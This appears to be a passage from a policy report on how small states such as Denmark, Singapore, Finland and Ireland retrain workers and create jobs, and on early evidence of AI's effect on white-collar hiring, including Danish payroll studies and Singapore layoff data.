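The scheme was originally for workers with little education. But an MP who backed its abolition told the Austrian Parliament in October 2025 that more than half of its users had an upper secondary qualification or a degree, and that the number using it to extend their parental leave had risen from 500 in 2010 to 7,200 in 2021.

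A new coalition in Austria abolished the country's paid education leave from the end of March 2025 to help balance the budget. The replacement has a budget of €150 million a year and no legal entitlement, though low earners get a higher minimum payment, according to ÖGB (2026), the Austrian trade union federation. Courses under the new scheme could start no earlier than 8 June 2026, so for 14 months almost nobody could begin a paid education leave.

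Finland's adult education allowance supported employees and self-employed people with long work histories while they studied, at a cost of roughly €200 million a year. Most recipients were women, many of them in health care and education. Petteri Orpo's government, which took office in 2023 wanting large savings, argued that the allowance did little for employment and mainly reached people who were already well educated. According to Kela, the social insurance agency, the allowance ended for studies beginning after July 2024, but existing students could draw it until the end of 2025. Parliament also abolished job alternation leave, in which an unemployed person filled in for an employee on leave, according to Job Market Finland's *Adult education allowance and job alternation leave to be abolished*. Denmark dropped its similar job rotation scheme the following year.

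All three schemes drew complaints that the wrong people were using them, which made them easy to cut. But governments cut them just as educated people in steady jobs began to have a reason to use them, since this is the group that will need to retrain if AI takes over professional work. Our accountant would have been a fairly typical user of the Austrian leave, and could have used it to get out of accounting before the layoffs began.

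The Finnish scheme also shows that a separate source of money offers little protection against abolition. Employers and employees paid for the allowance through their unemployment insurance contributions, according to PAM, a Finnish service workers' union. Austria's leave also drew on unemployment insurance. Both schemes were set up by law, so parliaments could abolish them. Sweden's TRR rests on a contract between employers and unions, and it survived the crisis of the 1990s and every change of government. It also costs much less than paying people to study for a year.

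### Ireland runs out of things to trade

Agreements between employers, unions and the state can also fail, particularly when the state has promised to pay for them. From 1987 to 2009, Irish governments, employers and unions negotiated a series of national agreements. Unions accepted modest pay rises in return for income tax cuts and consultation on welfare and employment policy. The first agreement was a response to high unemployment and a crisis in the public finances. Many credited the partnership with helping to create the boom that followed.

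Ireland's social partnership collapsed in the fiscal crisis of 2009. As tax revenue fell sharply early that year, the government imposed a pension levy on public employees and froze their pay. Talks on a further €1 billion cut in the public pay bill broke down on 4 December, according to Eurofound's *End of social partnership as public sector talks collapse* (2010). The unions had offered temporary unpaid leave instead of pay cuts. The government cut public pay by almost 7% on average, and the main employers' body, IBEC, withdrew from the private sector pay deal. Martin Wall concluded in the Irish Times article *The year the social partners filed for divorce* that the process "couldn't cope with the stresses of dealing with the recession".

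Ireland's social partnership lasted as long as each side gained from it. The labour lawyer Michael Doherty attributes its collapse to "extreme pragmatism", since none of the partners was committed to it on principle. In 1987 the government could promise lower taxes in exchange for wage restraint, but in 2009 it had to raise taxes and cut pay, so it had nothing to offer.

Narrower arrangements replaced Ireland's national pay agreements. In 2010 the public sector unions accepted the Croke Park agreement, in which the government promised no further pay cuts and no compulsory redundancies in return for reforms and a smaller workforce. By then, public pay had fallen by about 15% within 12 months, counting the pension levy, and Eurofound noted that there had been no major confrontation. Private sector pay bargaining moved to individual companies. Since 2016 employers, unions and ministers have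 met in a looser forum that doesn't set pay.

Unemployment in Ireland reached about 15%, and the country had to retrain people without a working partnership. Employers and unions sat on the board of FÁS, the national training agency, but a scandal over executives' expenses had already discredited it, and the government replaced it in 2013. The economy later recovered strongly without a return to national pay deals, which suggests that recovery did not depend on the partnership. However, Ireland relies heavily on American multinationals, so it is only loosely comparable to Denmark or Sweden.

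Denmark and Singapore have much stronger public finances than Ireland had in 2009, and fast automation would probably increase company profits even as it reduced payrolls. Governments that could tax those profits would still have something to offer employers and unions in negotiations. If the profits went mostly to AI companies abroad, these governments would be closer to Ireland's position.

### Denmark after 2008 and in the pandemic

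In all these countries, places were the easiest thing to expand. Sweden doubled its trainees in six months, and Singapore found more than 100,000 openings in about three. The first shortages were of things money can't buy quickly, such as good teaching, careful checks on claims, and employers with vacancies. Budgets came under pressure later, and in Ireland the political agreement broke down once the money to sustain it ran out.

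Denmark is the strongest evidence that a small state can do better. Days after the prime minister announced a lockdown in March 2020, the government, unions and employers agreed on a wage subsidy over a weekend. The state would pay 75% of the salaries of office staff sent home, up to a ceiling, and a larger share for hourly paid workers. Companies promised not to lay anyone off for economic reasons while they received the subsidy, and employees who were sent home gave up five days' holiday. Registered unemployment rose by about half by May but was below its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2021.

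Individual workers and companies probably could not have arranged this on their own, and the unions' consent mattered because the employees gave something up. But the subsidy worked by keeping people in jobs that still existed after the lockdown, so it has the same limits as short-time work when jobs disappear permanently.

The financial crisis of 2008 was a harder test, because a housing bust put many building workers out of jobs that didn't come back for years. By the EU's measure, Danish unemployment rose from about 3.5% in 2008 to about 7.5% in 2010. Workers kept changing jobs at a high rate, and the share of the labour force out of work for more than a year stayed well below the European average, so most people who lost a job found another reasonably soon. But unemployment was still about 7% in 2013 and about 5% in 2019. The 2008 figure came at the top of an unsustainable boom, so not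 all of the gap is a failure to recover, but absorption was slower than admirers of flexicurity had expected.

During this crisis, Denmark also cut back the unemployment benefits that flexicurity depends on. In 2010, with unemployment near its peak in the country's worst recession in decades, parliament reduced the maximum benefit period from four years to two and doubled the amount of work needed to qualify for a new one. When large numbers of people began to run out of benefits in 2013, the government had to set up temporary allowances for them.

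## Can a small state create the jobs that people retrain for?

In the 1990s Sweden had plenty of retraining places but too few job vacancies. Governments try to create vacancies through industrial policy, which means subsidies, tax rules, public investment and sometimes wage rules that favour particular kinds of business. Small states have mostly used it to attract employers from abroad, because their home markets can't support many large firms.

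### Singapore makes labour expensive

By the late 1970s Singapore had full employment and wanted factories that made more valuable goods. It had let in foreign workers to ease short-term shortages, but employers had come to rely on them, according to a note from the National Archives of Singapore. In 1979 the National Wages Council began three years of deliberately large pay rises. Firms that depended on cheap labour would have to mechanise, make better products or leave.

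The council recommended monthly pay rises of S$32 plus 5% for 1979, S$32 plus 7.5% for 1980, and S$32 plus 6% to 10% for 1981, according to a list from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. Someone who started on S$400 a month would have earned about S$580 to S$600 after three years, a rise of 45% to 50%. Someone on S$2,000 would have gained only 25% to 29%, so the flat sum raised the cost of low-paid work proportionally more. Employers also had to pay more into the compulsory savings scheme, the Central Provident Fund (CPF).

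Companies quickly took up higher-value work, and makers of cheaper goods moved abroad, according to SG101's *1979 to 1984*, part of an official history website. In 1985 Singapore had its first recession since independence. SG101's *The 1985 Recession* acknowledges that rising costs had made the country less competitive, though world demand for electronics and ships had also fallen. A committee under Lee Hsien Loong, then a junior minister and later prime minister, recommended wage restraint and a cut in employers' CPF contributions, which fell from 25% of pay to 10%. According to a history by NTUC, the unions accepted the cut and gave up pay rises that the wages council had recommended. By 1987 the economy was again growing at about 10%.

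Advocates of coordination can fairly claim this reversal as a success, because a market would probably have cut labour costs that far only after many more layoffs. But the same council had pushed those costs up. The benefit of the high-wage policy is also unclear, since South Korea and Taiwan moved into more valuable manufacturing in the same period without such a policy.

The policy assumed that better work would need people. A factory that replaced hand assembly with machines in 1980 had to hire technicians to run them. If Singapore raised the pay of accountants and analysts today, employers would have one more reason to buy AI.

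### Sector plans and the 2026 review

Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), which courts foreign investors, opened training centres in the 1970s with employers such as Tata, Rollei and Philips. From 2016 the government wrote transformation plans for 23 industries with companies, trade associations and unions, and gave grants to firms that wanted to upgrade. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Impact Evaluation of Enterprise Singapore’s Enterprise Development Grant* found that firms with grants raised revenue and value added more than similar firms without them, but it did not measure jobs.

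The Economic Survey of Singapore's *Estimating the Spillover Effects from EDB-Supported Firms* (2025) examined how firms supported by EDB affected jobs and pay at other firms between 2012 and 2019. It measured each ordinary firm's exposure by how much the firm had in common with EDB-supported firms, for example in the age, sex and pay of its staff. A 10% increase in exposure raised a firm's local employment by 1.5% and local wages by 1.6%. Most of the gain came through the labour market, probably because EDB-supported firms trained people whom other firms later hired. Firms in industries that sold to EDB-supported firms did slightly worse.

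Some of this may not be a spillover, because a local firm that employs the same sort of people as a multinational may grow for the same reasons.

EDB (2026) secured S$14.2 billion in fixed-asset investment commitments in 2025, 5% more than the year before, but expects them to create 15,700 jobs, down from 18,700 from the previous year's commitments. Spread over five years, that is about 3,100 jobs a year, fewer than the number of people employers retrenched in the second quarter of 2026 alone. About two-thirds of the new jobs should pay more than S$5,000 a month, so many would suit a laid-off professional. The one-year fall may only reflect the mix of projects, since chip plants employ few people per dollar invested.

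The government expects the change to last. The Economic Strategy Review warned in June 2026 that the same growth would no longer create as many jobs, and it expects growth of only 2% to 3% a year over the next decade. Tan See Leng, by then a trade and industry minister, repeated the warning in August (Liang, 2026, *AI will drive Singapore’s economic growth, but may not fuel job creation*). Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, said a day later that he did not expect immediate job losses across the economy (Low, 2026, *Singapore cannot assume economic growth will create as many jobs*).

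### Finland after Nokia

At the end of 2007 Nokia made about half of the world's smartphones, and at its peak it employed more than 23,000 people in Finland. The iPhone and Android phones then took most of its customers. In February 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace its own operating system with Microsoft's, and it began to cut staff heavily.

About the same time, Nokia launched a programme called Bridge for the people who had to leave. The BBC's *The upside to being let go by Nokia* describes how it offered 18,000 employees in 13 countries help with finding a job, training for a new profession, or support to start a company. The programme cost Nokia about €50 million, or less than €3,000 a person. According to Future Skills Centre's *Nokia’s bridge program*, 60% of them knew their next step on the day they left, and they started 1,000 companies. Staff at sites due to close or shrink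 also kept developing and making new products, which accounted for a third of Nokia's phone sales in 2011 and 2012.

*Structural change in the ICT sector* used linked worker and employer records to follow more than 20,000 people who left Nokia in Finland between 2009 and 2014. By 2017 more than three-quarters had new jobs, often in services. An earlier version of the paper reported that 9.6% were unemployed, and the rest had retired or begun to study. People with more education and those who had held senior posts did best. Leavers in Southwest Finland, where Nokia closed its Salo factory, did worse than those around Helsinki and Oulu.

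These are good results for such a large collapse, but they don't meet the two-year test, because they are from 2017, three to eight years after people left. They also don't show that Bridge helped, because nobody compared its users with similar people who had no such programme, and well-educated engineers might have found work anyway.

Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and soon made large job cuts of its own. The Finnish government responded with grants for companies that wanted to digitise, EU money for new technology projects, and a campaign to bring in foreign IT firms. The economy ministry found that almost 90% of the people Microsoft laid off got new jobs, according to Computer Weekly's *Finlands IT sector recovers after break up of Nokia*. Like the placement rates that Swedish job security councils publish, this figure has no comparison group.

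The Finnish engineers could stay in their occupation after losing their employer because companies around the world were short of people who could write software or design radio equipment. Several of these companies opened offices in Finland to hire them. The state's main contribution was to advertise that the engineers were available, which would not have worked if the companies could have bought software to do the same work.

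Finland as a whole did much less well. Its output took about a decade to return to its 2008 level, and unemployment passed 9% in 2015. Industrial policy helped the engineers find work, but it did not produce another company on Nokia's scale.

### Ireland's foreign employers

Ireland offers foreign companies low taxes, English-speaking graduates and access to the EU market. Its investment agency, IDA Ireland, supports firms that employ about 300,000 people, more than a tenth of the workforce.

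It is hard to tell how much of this was due to policy. Ireland had offered exporters low taxes since the 1950s and was still poor in the 1980s. Growth took off only when American firms wanted a base inside the new European single market, while national wage agreements were also holding down labour costs. In a 1989 doctoral thesis, *The International Competitiveness Of the Small European State in the 1980s*, Singer drew on more than a hundred interviews in four countries and judged that Sweden and Switzerland were competitive because employers, unions, banks and government consulted each other systematically, while confused consultation in Ireland and Denmark produced incoherent policy. Within five years Sweden was in its worst slump since the 1930s and Ireland was starting to boom, which suggests that a decade of growth is a poor guide to the quality of a country's institutions.

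Ireland's weakness is that managers abroad decide whether the jobs stay. In 2026 Meta began laying off about a fifth of its Dublin staff, perhaps 350 people. Workday, which makes personnel software, put up to 80 Dublin jobs at risk but went ahead with its AI centre there, according to The Irish Times' *Workday to cut jobs in Dublin HQ* (2026). Hayes (2026), in *Ireland’s tech workers are learning the hard way*, blames Ireland's economic model. American technology firms in Ireland seldom bargain with unions, so a joint body would have little influence over them.

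So far other companies have made up for the cuts. Employment in the Irish technology sector grew faster in May than at any time in the previous year, according to The Irish Times' *Employment in tech sector rose at steepest rate for a year* (2026). But this may not last. In a July editorial, The Irish Times (2026) called IDA Ireland's results exceptional but suggested that the period of rapid job growth might be ending. An October survey found that entry-level hiring had fallen by 16% in sectors where AI assists workers, according to The Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026).

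### Denmark's one big industry

In the OECD's 2026 survey of Denmark, Klein and Botev report that the pharmaceutical industry's share of GDP has risen by five percentage points since 2019, to 9%. The industry produced about 40% of the country's growth over that time. Novo Nordisk, which sells anti-obesity drugs around the world, makes up most of the industry.

The industry employed 71% more people in 2024 than in 2019, but the increase was only 8% of Denmark's job growth. Much of the production takes place in factories abroad, even though the national accounts count the sales as Danish exports. The industry also buys relatively little from other Danish firms, so its growth creates few jobs elsewhere in Denmark.

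Denmark has nonetheless come to depend on it. Between 2022 and 2024 the industry's share of job growth rose to a quarter. In September 2025 Novo Nordisk, which was losing customers to an American rival, announced 9,000 job cuts, about 5,000 of them in Denmark. Klein and Botev warn that if any of the largest Danish companies failed or moved abroad, the country would lose output, investment and corporate tax.

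No Danish government planned this boom. Novo Nordisk's predecessors started making insulin in the 1920s, and the state contributed mostly indirectly, through free universities, public research and company law. Danish law lets non-profit foundations hold controlling stakes in companies, which protects the companies from takeover and tends to keep them in the country. A government can copy those rules, but it can't expect them to lead to a blockbuster drug within the two years when accountants need new jobs.

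### Why these tools needed scarce skills

A small state can attract companies by offering something they struggle to find elsewhere. Singapore, Ireland and Finland offered skilled people, along with good courts and easy access to large markets. They attracted foreign firms, moved into higher-value work and trained people for specific employers, all on the assumption that employers would always want more skilled people than they could find.

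Suppose a company needs a regional accounts office with 100 staff. Each employee costs S$100,000 a year in Singapore and S$40,000 in a cheaper city, so Singapore costs S$6 million a year more. Singapore's better staff are worth S$5 million a year to the company, and its courts, connections and taxes are worth another S$2 million. The company chooses Singapore and is S$1 million a year better off.

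Then AI reduces the office to 20 people. Singapore now costs only S$1.2 million more. If software does the skilled part of the work equally well in both cities, the advantage of better staff disappears, but the S$2 million advantage in courts, connections and taxes remains. The company still chooses Singapore because it is S$0.8 million better off there. Singapore keeps the office but loses 80 jobs, and it would have to attract four more offices like it to get them back. A country that had only skilled staff to offer would probably lose the office too.

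These numbers are invented, but the pattern is similar to what has happened in Singapore, where investment has risen while job commitments have fallen, and at Workday, which decided to cut staff but keep its AI centre.

Moving up the value chain also becomes harder. Factory workers' children could become accountants and engineers because those occupations were growing, but AI now does much of that work. Training for a named employer works when the employer knows what it will need in two years, and few employers can be sure of that now. The gains that EDB-supported firms pass on to others would shrink if local firms could buy know-how as software instead of hiring people who had learned it at a multinational.

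In Singapore, however, firms' revenue was 16% higher and their employment 8% higher a year after they adopted AI, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Revenue, employment improve with business AI use* (2026), a summary of a trade ministry study. If AI lets a firm win that much business, an office might grow instead of shrinking to 20 people. But firms often buy new technology when they are already expanding, and adopters may have taken some of their new business from competitors, which then needed fewer staff.

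### Jobs in checking AI

Optimists reply that AI creates new scarcities, such as trusted auditors. A bank that uses AI to approve loans has to show regulators that the system is fair and accurate, and it may pay more for an auditor from a country whose courts and regulators it trusts. The Economic Strategy Review recommends that Singapore leave the largest models to others and become a trusted place to test and deploy AI, selling services in governance, audit, assurance and risk management. Customers could come from anywhere, so the size of the home market would not limit the number of jobs. Accountants already check other people's figures, so they would also have less to relearn to audit AI than to become nurses.

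Singapore has gained few new jobs of this kind so far. AMI Labs, an AI company founded by the researcher Yann LeCun, expects to have about 20 staff there within a year. PwC is investing S$4 million over three years in a Singapore hub for advice on trade, enough to pay about a dozen specialists if all of it went on salaries. More than 70 companies have AI centres in the country. If each employed 100 people, which is probably generous, they would provide about 7,000 jobs, or 0.2% of the workforce.

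The British government estimated in 2024 that about 12,500 people in Britain worked in AI assurance, the business of testing and auditing AI systems. That is about 0.04% of British workers, and the same share of Singapore's workers would be about 1,400 people. If Singapore's share were ten times Britain's, it would have about 14,000.

Checking AI systems is a young field and could grow quickly, as cybersecurity did, but it is office work, and AI can already do much of it. A law requiring a person to sign off on each system would protect some jobs, though one auditor with good software could sign off on many systems. Singapore would also be checking systems against rules written mostly by larger markets such as the EU.

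### Jobs in care and skilled trades

The Economic Strategy Review expects early childhood education, allied health, social services and skilled trades to hold up better than office work. Community, social and personal services, which include schools, hospitals and public administration, already employ 23% of Singapore's workers, compared with 17% for finance, information technology and professional services combined.

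If those three office sectors lost a fifth of their jobs, about 120,000 people would need other work. Community, social and personal services would have to grow by 15% to take them all. The table compares this with the jobs on offer.

| Possible source of jobs in Singapore | Jobs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Investment commitments made in 2025 | 15,700 over five years | EDB's forecast |
| Corporate AI centres | 7,000 | 70 centres with 100 staff each |
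| AI assurance | 1,400 to 14,000 | One to ten times Britain's share of workers |
| Nurses, allied health workers and care staff | 24,000 by 2030 | The health ministry's projection of extra staff needed |

Even with the highest figures, these add up to only about 61,000 jobs, half the number needed, and some of the AI jobs may be counted twice. Many more vacancies would open in every sector as people retire and change jobs, but new graduates and laid-off workers from other industries would apply for those too.

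Care jobs also need funding from taxpayers or patients, because hospitals can't earn their wage bills by exporting. If 24,000 care workers cost S$60,000 a year each, they would need S$1.4 billion a year. Denmark's pharmaceutical boom may help more by funding care jobs than by creating jobs in the industry, because the state can tax a profitable exporter and use the money to hire nurses. Danish foundations keep control of such companies in Denmark, whereas Ireland's corporate tax comes largely from a handful of American multinationals that could book their profits elsewhere.

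Moving into an entry-level job can be quick. New staff in Singapore's community care organisations train for up to 12 weeks. The Economic Strategy Review describes Pauleen Teo, who became an executive at a community hospital with no healthcare experience. Skilled trades take longer, and Singapore is only starting to pilot apprenticeships for electricians.

Pay is the main difficulty. The review acknowledges that many jobs in these sectors are underpaid and offer little progression, and it recommends higher wages and less reliance on cheap foreign labour. Heng (2026), in *Economic Strategy Review makes a case not just for staying the course*, points out that workers may have to accept lower pay under some of the review's proposals. For example, an accountant earning S$6,500 a month who took a care job at S$4,000 would lose 38% of their pay, so the new job would be far from comparable work.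 To limit the loss to 10%, the government would have to top up the worker's pay by S$1,850 a month, or about S$22,000 a year, for as long as the gap lasted.

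## How fast AI is reaching white-collar work in Denmark and Singapore

A top-up of S$22,000 a year per worker would cost S$22 million a year for a thousand former accountants and S$2.6 billion for 120,000 office workers. The cost to a small state therefore depends on how many office jobs are lost and how quickly. Denmark has unusually good evidence on these job losses because its statistics office can link surveys of AI use to payroll records for the whole country. Singapore's evidence is newer and more limited.

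### Which firms use AI

The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, according to Bonin and colleagues at Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank. The bank's podcast *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) put the share at 59% by September 2026. Danish firms use AI more than firms in any other EU country.

Singapore is some way behind Denmark. The Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Among Firms* (2026) reports that 28.5% of firms had adopted AI in early 2026, but only 3.8% had fully integrated it into their core business. Adoption is much higher among large firms, at 76.4% for those with more than 500 employees and 27.2% for those with fewer than 200, according to the ministry's *Written answer to PQ on breakdown of AI adopting firms* (2026).

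Surveys of firms also miss the AI use that employees start on their own. In Denmark, about 41% of workers in exposed occupations whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, according to Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Some Singaporean accountants at firms that report no AI use presumably use chatbots too.

### Two Danish studies

Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The statistics office invited 115,000 people in these jobs to take a survey in late 2023 and another 115,000 in late 2024, and received about 25,000 usable responses each time. The economists linked the responses to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, so they could compare chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces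 that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

Workers who used chatbots and whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT's launch, the pay and hours of users and non-users have moved together, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. Total hours and hiring of young people also didn't change at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, relative to other workplaces.

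The work did change. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most chatbot users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had produced, so finishing a task faster did not necessarily mean having less work overall.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and pay for those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than for other Danish workers. This gives some support to the market view that people adapt without a programme. But the moves were mostly into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications, and on average their new occupations were more exposed to AI than their old ones.

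Bonin and colleagues compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industries that reported no AI use. They projected each firm's employment forward from its growth in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far actual employment fell short of the projection. Both groups stayed close to their projected paths until 2023. Two years after adoption, employment at the AI users was about 6% below its projected path, relative to the other firms, and by late 2025 the gap was about 11%. An earlier version, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), presented in June, put the two-year gap at 8%.

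Because the adopters hired less, the number of staff with less than two years' service fell about a quarter below trend. The shortfall was largest among young, university-educated workers. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. At our logistics company, a 25% shortfall would mean six accountants where there would have been eight, with nobody laid off.

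All of the gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, which ended about 15% below trend. Larger adopters kept their total headcount on trend but moved jobs out of exposed occupations.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Compared with | Workplaces that did not encourage them | Firms in the same industry reporting no AI use |
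| Data end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Employment | No difference, with effects above 2% ruled out | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |
| Pay | No difference | No difference |

### How both can be right

The extra year of data explains only part of the disagreement. In December 2024, the last month in Humlum and Vestergaard's data, adopters in the central bank's study were already about 6% below trend, three times the largest effect consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's results.

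The choice of comparison group probably matters more. Many people at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots were using them anyway, so Humlum and Vestergaard were comparing heavier use with lighter use. An employer that began encouraging chatbots in autumn 2024 would also count as an adopter, though it had hardly had time to change its hiring. The central bank compared firms that reported no use with firms that had by then been using AI for one to two years.

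The two studies also cover different employers. Humlum and Vestergaard include teachers, and a school doesn't need fewer teachers just because lesson plans take less time to write. They also sampled people who were in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so a small company that had already lost its last office clerk couldn't appear. Firm size may explain some of the remaining difference, if large workplaces weigh more heavily in Humlum and Vestergaard's results. It can't explain all of it, because the central bank economists found a similar pattern in June when they gave large firms more weight.

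The central bank's method also has a weakness, because it projects three years ahead from growth in 2021 and 2022, which included the rebound from the pandemic. Suppose adopters grew by 4% a year in the rebound and other firms by 2%, and then both slowed to 1%. After three years, adopters would be about 8% below their projected path and the others about 3% below theirs. That gap of more than five points would arise without AI and widen steadily, as the measured gap did.

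It isn't obvious why an error of this kind would affect exposed occupations more than three times as much as others, though hiring in IT did boom in those years. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall, since a firm might adopt AI because it already plans to grow without hiring. The 11% is probably too high an estimate of AI's effect. But it seems likely that some small firms that adopted AI early hired fewer people as a result, while most workplaces used chatbots to rearrange existing work.

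Evidence from other countries tends to support the milder reading. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues used data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. To keep a firm's own growth plans from distorting the result, they predicted each European firm's AI use from the adoption rates of similar American firms. AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment in the short run. These results are averages, so employment could still have fallen at the smallest firms.

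### Young workers

In Denmark, employment of young people in occupations highly exposed to AI has dropped significantly since ChatGPT's launch, while employment of people over 50 in those occupations has risen, according to *AI and Its Impact on Jobs, Skill Requirements, and Wages*, a CEFAU brief by Aarhus University researchers. The total number of jobs has not fallen.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline, but at most about a quarter of it came from workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. People early in their careers made up about 8% of employment before ChatGPT, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points by the end of 2024. Even if every workplace that encouraged chatbots had cut back on young workers as much as the estimates allow, that would explain only 0.14 points of the fall. Using a different method, Bonin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the fall in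 employment in AI-exposed industries to firms that adopted AI, and the rest to firms in those industries shrinking whether or not they used it.

Higher interest rates or a slowdown after the pandemic hiring boom could explain the remainder. Humlum and Vestergaard also raise the possibility that some firms may have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work soon. Both studies would miss this, because they count a firm that freezes hiring before it buys any software as a non-adopter. Whatever the cause, these young people were not laid off, and the institutions mostly respond to layoffs.

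The Aarhus brief also describes research on German workers, which found that exposure to AI was associated with lower average pay for accountants, architects and programmers and higher pay for less-educated workers. Neither Danish study finds any change in pay so far. If the German pattern spread, an accountant could keep the job but earn less than what counts as comparable income.

### Singapore's layoffs

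Singapore's employers have laid off more people in each quarter of 2026. They laid off 3,830 in the first quarter and 4,620 in the second, according to AsiaOne's *Retrenchments rise in Q2 as firms restructure* (2026). The preliminary figure for the third quarter is 4,800, the highest since late 2020, according to Lim's *Retrenchments in Singapore inch up in Q3 2026* (2026). The nine-month total is 13,250, or about one in every 180 employees.

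Job vacancies in Singapore fell from 77,700 in December 2025 to 73,300 in March 2026 (Salim, *More retrenchments in Singapore in Q1 of 2026 as job vacancies drop*, 2026) and were still falling in the second quarter (CNA, *Singapore retrenchments rise sharply in Q2 amid falling vacancies*, 2026). Fewer laid-off workers were finding new jobs. In the first quarter, the retrenchment rate rose most sharply among degree holders and older workers, which the ministry attributed to restructuring in professional and knowledge-intensive industries (CNA, *Singapore retrenchments climb in Q1*, 2026).

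The wider labour market is still strong. Total employment grew by 27,700 in the third quarter, more than double the second-quarter increase, and unemployment among citizens and permanent residents was 3.0%. But foreign workers took most of the new jobs, largely in construction and manufacturing, while resident employment grew mainly in essential and public services. An accountant would probably have to take a pay cut to move into any of these sectors.

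Graduates have also found it harder to get full-time permanent jobs. In the universities' joint employment survey, 79.5% of 2024 graduates in the labour force had one about six months after their final exams, down from 84.1% a year earlier. AI was probably not the main reason, because few Singaporean firms were using it extensively by then and the years just after the pandemic had been unusually good for graduates.

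### How much of this is due to AI?

The government records "business reorganisation" as the main reason for layoffs. That label could cover both a company that replaces its accountants with software and one that moves its accounts office to Kuala Lumpur. The ministry has said it will keep reviewing how it collects data on the reasons for layoffs, according to People Matters (2026).

The ministry also surveyed firms from January to March 2026, according to Marketing-Interactive's *AI adoption still stuck at the starting line for most firms* (2026). Human Resources Online (2026) reports that 6.2% of firms said AI had led them to cut staff or hire less, while 18.9% had redesigned jobs. The ministry concluded that AI was complementing workers more than replacing them.

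Managers can report layoffs fairly reliably but are less able to estimate how many people they would have hired without AI, and in Denmark nearly all of the measured shortfall was in hiring. Job redesign can also reduce the number of jobs, as when two accountants take over the work of three and the third retires.

The trade ministry study found that Singaporean firms had more staff after they adopted AI. This is only weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because the study identified AI users from their job advertisements, and firms that advertise jobs are more likely than most to be growing.

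Singapore's data are compatible with AI causing very few of the layoffs or a fair number of them. The Danish results suggest a reason to expect a small effect so far, because the shortfall in Denmark came from small firms that adopted AI early, while in Singapore the firms most likely to have adopted it are large. If the same pattern holds, the effect on hiring would come later, as small Singaporean firms catch up. Singapore could test this by linking the ministry's survey to the monthly savings contributions that employers already report for each worker.

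### How fast the models are improving

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

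Software is a favourable case for AI, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is closer to ordinary office work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest public model had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of its own previous model and of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

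A freelance project has a clear brief and a clear end, while an accountant also has to know which supplier always invoices late, chase colleagues for receipts and answer to the auditor if the accounts are wrong. Somebody also has to check the work of a model that succeeds on only 41% of projects.

### Why data from 2025 can't settle what happens next

The Danish payroll data end in late 2025, when the best AI agent could complete one in forty freelance projects. The data therefore measure how firms responded to chatbots that drafted text and code, not to agents that finish whole projects.

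A higher AI success rate may not affect hiring until it passes a threshold, and may then have a large effect. Suppose a company pays a freelancer S$500 for a piece of analysis. It can try AI first for S$20, plus S$50 for someone to check the result, and hire the freelancer only if the AI fails.

| AI's success rate | Average cost per project (S$) | Change from using only the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
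| 2.5% | 558 | +12% |
| 14% | 500 | 0% |
| 21% | 465 | −7% |
| 41.3% | 364 | −27% |

These costs are invented, but any company that has to pay for checking faces a similar threshold. In this example, trying AI first would have wasted money in late 2025. A year later, it cuts the company's bill by a quarter and removes two in five of the freelancer's jobs.

Wider adoption could also reveal effects that are now too small to see. Suppose firms with fewer than 100 staff employ half of a country's private-sector workers, and employment at each one that adopts AI ends up 15% below trend, as in Denmark. If 15% of these firms adopt, the shortfall is about 1% of private-sector jobs, which ordinary turnover easily hides. If 59% adopt, it is more than 4%. The second figure assumes that late adopters respond like early ones and that other firms don't hire the workers the adopters pass over, and neither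 is certain.

The effect is also getting harder to measure. Bonin and colleagues needed firms without AI for comparison, but by 2025 so many firms used it that the rest were no longer a credible benchmark. Their paper appeared about nine months after its data ended. If METR's rate held, the length of task that AI could complete grew more than fivefold in that time.

Job losses won't necessarily keep pace with the technology. About half of Danish adopters said AI had not yet been profitable for them, and very few firms in Singapore have built it into their core business. The Danish shortfall took nearly three years to reach 11%. Danish central bank governor Signe Krogstrup said she could not rule out a fall in employment, but that AI might also help create enough new firms and jobs to raise it, according to B.T.'s *Analyse* (2026).

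Slow adjustment inside firms offers only limited protection. An accounts department that lost staff at Denmark's usual rate of 22% a year and replaced nobody would be 39% smaller after two years and 53% smaller after three. The decline would be slower if no other firm was hiring, because staff would leave less often.

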